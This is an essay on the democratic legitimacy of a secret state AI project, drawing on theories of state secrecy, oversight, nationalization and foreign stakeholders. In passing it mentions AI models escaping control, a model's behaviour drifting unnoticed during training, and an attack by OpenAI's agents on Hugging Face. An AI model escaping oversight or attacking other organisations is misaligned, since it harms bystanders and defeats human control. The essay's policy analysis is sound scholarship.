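Thompson himself thinks that some secrecy is legitimate. In a 1999 article, he argued that the conflict arises within democracy because voters want to hold officials to account but also want some policies that work only if officials keep quiet. *People’s Right to Know and State Secrecy* summarizes his view that secrecy is justified if it is necessary, or if there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The second condition means that people openly debate and approve the rules for keeping secrets, though not the secrets themselves. For example, voters can approve of undercover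 policing without learning the officers' names.

Gutmann and Thompson turned the idea into a test, which Sagar quotes. Under this test, officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself, and the public must know that they are withholding the details. Citizens must be able to decide on the policy beforehand and review the details afterward.

People can authorize a kind of decision without seeing each one, which answers much of the argument against secrecy. A court's judgment, for example, binds the losing side because a court gave it, whether or not that side agrees with the reasoning. Philosophers call this feature of authority content-independence, and *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* uses it to approach the problem of state secrets. If authority works this way, an official's decision can bind a citizen who never sees it, but she needs to know that the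 office exists and what it may decide.

Immanuel Kant's test sounds stricter. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general principle behind it, could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the test may still allow actual secrecy, because it applies only to the maxim. A secret project would probably pass if its maxim were to build AI to defend the country's networks and keep the weights from thieves, but it would fail if its maxim were to build an AI that voters would stop if they knew about it.

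Pozen uses his distinction between deep and shallow secrets to explain a limit of advance approval. He treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Voters can sensibly approve a system of shallow secrets because they will know roughly what officials are keeping from them. Pozen compares a vote to let a president keep deep secrets with a vote to give up the right to vote. People who agreed to deep secrets would have no way to find out what they had agreed to, so they could not change their minds.

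He also argues that officials can get many of the benefits of secrecy without depth. Everyone knows that Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and the justices can still speak frankly. Depth does sometimes help, as when health officials study a new virus quietly for a while to avoid a panic. But whether preventing panic matters more than letting people take precautions is not a medical question, and those officials would be deciding it alone.

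### Is necessity enough?

Thompson's appeal to necessity might still justify a deep secret. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the Manhattan Project's secrecy by arguing that self-preservation is "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". A defender of a secret AI project could make the same argument about a race with China.

Mokrosinska doubts that necessity can give anyone authority. If a rule allows secrecy once a threat is grave enough, officials can lower the threshold for each new threat. She gives the example of the British government, which used a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional.

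Her argument may be too broad, since it seems to count against every emergency power, and institutions sometimes keep such powers within limits. South Korea's National Assembly voted down President Yoon's martial law within hours, but it could do so only because he had announced it. The danger she describes is much greater when only the people who declare the emergency know about it.

Mokrosinska says a secret act can be vindicated without being justified, a distinction she takes from the philosopher David Owen. Justifying an act requires reasons its defenders could have given beforehand. An act is vindicated if the community later has no reason, all things considered, to regret it, even though the leaders had no right to do it. Many Americans would say the Manhattan Project was vindicated in this way. Relying on later vindication is riskier for an AI project, because it requires a public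 that is still free to judge. If the project lost control of its model, or helped a president stay in office illegally, there might be no free public left to judge it.

### Rule by the people who know

Even if voters approve the rules for secrecy, someone has to check that officials obey them. Sagar doubts that citizens can ever have good reason to trust whoever does the checking. If the executive decides which reasons it can safely give in public, it can give vague ones. If a committee oversees the secrets, its members cannot each be free to reveal them, so a majority presumably decides what to disclose. That majority may cover for a president of its own party or leak to embarrass one from the other party. Some committees will do the job well, but the public cannot tell which. Sagar concludes that democracies rely on leaks, and therefore largely on the personal virtues of the people who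 leak and the institutions that publish.

The secrecy of the US intelligence budget, one of Sagar's examples, has since turned out better than he expected. For decades the government resisted publishing even the total. CIA director William Colby once told Congress that a single figure would start a debate about why it went up or down. In 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress required the government to publish an annual total, and no serious harm is known to have followed. So a legislature can sometimes overrule the executive about what the public may know. Overseers with different loyalties can also check one another. A judge, an opposition senator and a scientist chosen by lot would find it harder to collude than the majority on a committee. These checks give citizens better grounds for trust than Sagar allows, though not proof.

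In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had let a small group of officials and specialists take over decisions about nuclear war, in effect accepting what Plato called rule by guardians. Guardians would deserve to rule only if they knew better than other people what was good for everyone, and physicists and strategists have no special knowledge of that. Similarly, an AI researcher may be the best judge of how likely a model is to escape control, but she is no better placed than anyone else to say whether a two percent chance of that is worth taking to stay ahead of China.

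In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, study an issue for about a year and announce its conclusions, so that not every voter would have to master the subject. A thousand people probably could not keep a project's training methods secret, but they could say how much risk the country should accept without knowing those methods.

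Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. Under the Constitution, war requires a decision by Congress, and fighting one used to require many soldiers, who could refuse. Nuclear weapons let a president kill millions of people without Congress or many soldiers. Scarry relies partly on the Second Amendment, which she reads as spreading military power among the people. That reading is unusual, and the Supreme Court did not adopt it when it interpreted the amendment in 2008. Her point about soldiers doesn't depend on that reading, and would apply to any AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials.

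Scarry's argument also shows that publicity is not enough to make a project democratically legitimate. The public knows about nuclear weapons and Congress funds them every year, but the President alone can order their use. An openly approved AI project could be just as undemocratic if the law left its most dangerous decisions to the President alone.

### Three imagined projects

Suppose a president pays for a hidden project out of existing intelligence accounts and tells only the Gang of Eight. Because voters elected him knowing that presidents keep secrets, he could claim authority to keep the kinds they expect, such as the names of spies, but hardly to hide a system that might replace much of the government. Telling the eight legislators helps a little. Pozen argues that a secret becomes somewhat more democratic when more kinds of representatives know it, even if the public never does.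 But the eight could not consult their constituents, and nobody outside would know whether they had objected. A few weeks of silence might be excusable while officials worked out what they had discovered, but years of secret training would not be, and the project would have no right to use the resulting system on anyone.

Suppose Congress, after a public debate, creates a project to build AI that defends computer networks. The law bans using it on Americans' private messages and requires a new vote before any model helps train its successor. The project ends after four years unless Congress renews it. The weights, the training methods and the details of its defenses stay secret. This project could pass Gutmann and Thompson's test, as long as citizens later learned enough to judge it.

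Citizens could also hold the government to the reasons it gave. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson observe that the Bush administration gave public reasons for invading Iraq, such as the threat of weapons of mass destruction. This gave critics more basis to keep disputing the decision.

A public charter does not guarantee that officials will follow it. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. For example, everyone might know that the chartered project kept its usage logs secret without suspecting that the logs recorded searches of private messages. The project would stay legitimate only if someone outside the executive could read the logs and report a violation. If the chartering law only told the President to build "advanced AI for national security", it would authorize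 almost anything and give voters little say over what the project did.

Finally, suppose that two years later the chartered project secretly begins training a model to sway public opinion in allied countries. The law and the funding are still in place, and voters still think they know what they approved. In one respect the new work is harder to challenge than the hidden project, because people tend to stop asking a question they believe they have settled. The original vote does not cover the new purpose, a point the federal appeals court in New York made about the NSA's telephone records program. The influence campaign would therefore have no authority, although the defensive work would keep its own. If the campaign were exposed, voters would have good reason to stop trusting officials with either.

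Engineers will alter their methods every week, and not every change needs a new vote. A fair test is whether a legislator who had supported the law would reasonably want another vote if she knew about the change. AI complicates this because a model's behavior can shift during training without anyone choosing it. Officials who haven't noticed the shift aren't hiding it, but they are running a system that nobody authorized. If they find out and don't disclose it, they are secretly changing the project's purpose.

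### The comparison with private laboratories

Defenders of nationalization object that private laboratories also make decisions in secret, and that nobody elected their leaders. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* quotes Senator Sanders's complaint that a handful of billionaires have developed AI with "virtually no democratic input". Ackerman writes that most people "have no visibility into the labs", so they can only wonder whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or defrauding investors.

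If a company's model could do irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk, the company has no right to take that risk for them. This is a good objection to the way companies now work. A company may also keep a new capability secret for months before announcing it.

Secrecy at private AI companies does not excuse state secrecy, because a hidden government project would escape three checks that apply to companies. Congress can regulate a company, courts can order it to hand over documents, and its employees can usually say why they quit. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, for example, he said publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

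Ackerman's own route to public control would raise doubts about its legitimacy. He set it out in November 2025 in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. He argued that if AI is as vital to national security as its makers claim, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires. When the companies needed a bailout, he wrote, the government should take something close to full control using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national security. He expected judges to be reluctant to intervene, and suggested that a "clever congressional staffer" might slip a lapsed power to requisition property back into the law. Public ownership is supposed to be better because the public authorizes it, but a seizure that relied on an unnoticed clause and judges' deference would have little public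 authorization.

A publicly owned AI project doesn't have to be secret. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning the two companies' research arms into national laboratories under Congress if the companies fail as businesses. Local or regional utilities would run the data centers. Schneier and Sanders expect the most important models to become "open, transparent and responsive" to the public, and note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. But making a laboratory national doesn't guarantee openness, since Los Alamos is a national laboratory and does classified work. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) also warns that elites could keep control of AI under public ownership.

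Adam Thierer rejects government ownership in any form, including partial stakes. Writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, he argues that officials with a stake in AI companies would pressure them over their models' output. As evidence that officials would use such power, he points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. He thinks competition among many models protects people better, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulations to ownership.

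Competition protects customers much better than bystanders. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics can switch to another, but Hugging Face could not opt out of the attack by OpenAI's agents. General regulations could address such risks only if regulators knew what companies were doing internally, so Thierer's alternative requires more openness than companies now offer. With that openness, private laboratories under public rules could be legitimate, and so could a government project with a precise public charter. A secret government project has a weaker claim to legitimacy than either, because it combines a laboratory's secrecy with the state's power to punish anyone who reveals it.

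### People in other countries

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and would have no vote on an American AI project, whether public or private. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl considered the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in it. He found the principle attractive but hard to apply, because each decision affects a different group. A sufficiently powerful AI project would affect nearly everyone, and there is no way to hold a worldwide vote on it.

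People abroad have faced this problem before. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over part of the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered for the United Nations. The islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The United States continued testing there until 1958 but had to defend itself in public. The explosion was too large to hide, whereas people harmed by a secret AI system used for hacking or propaganda might never learn the cause.

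More realistically, a government could owe foreigners notice that a project exists, a way to complain, and limits on how it may use AI against them, similar to the limits Germany's constitution places on surveillance abroad. Foreign governments can regulate American companies that sell AI in their countries, but they would have no comparable power over a secret US project.

Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI. In a paper described by Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, they criticized the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI, writing that it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Sabotage is not a democratic check, and the governments behind it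 may not answer to voters. But if a project's aims and limits were public, rivals would have something definite to negotiate about and somewhat less reason to assume the worst.
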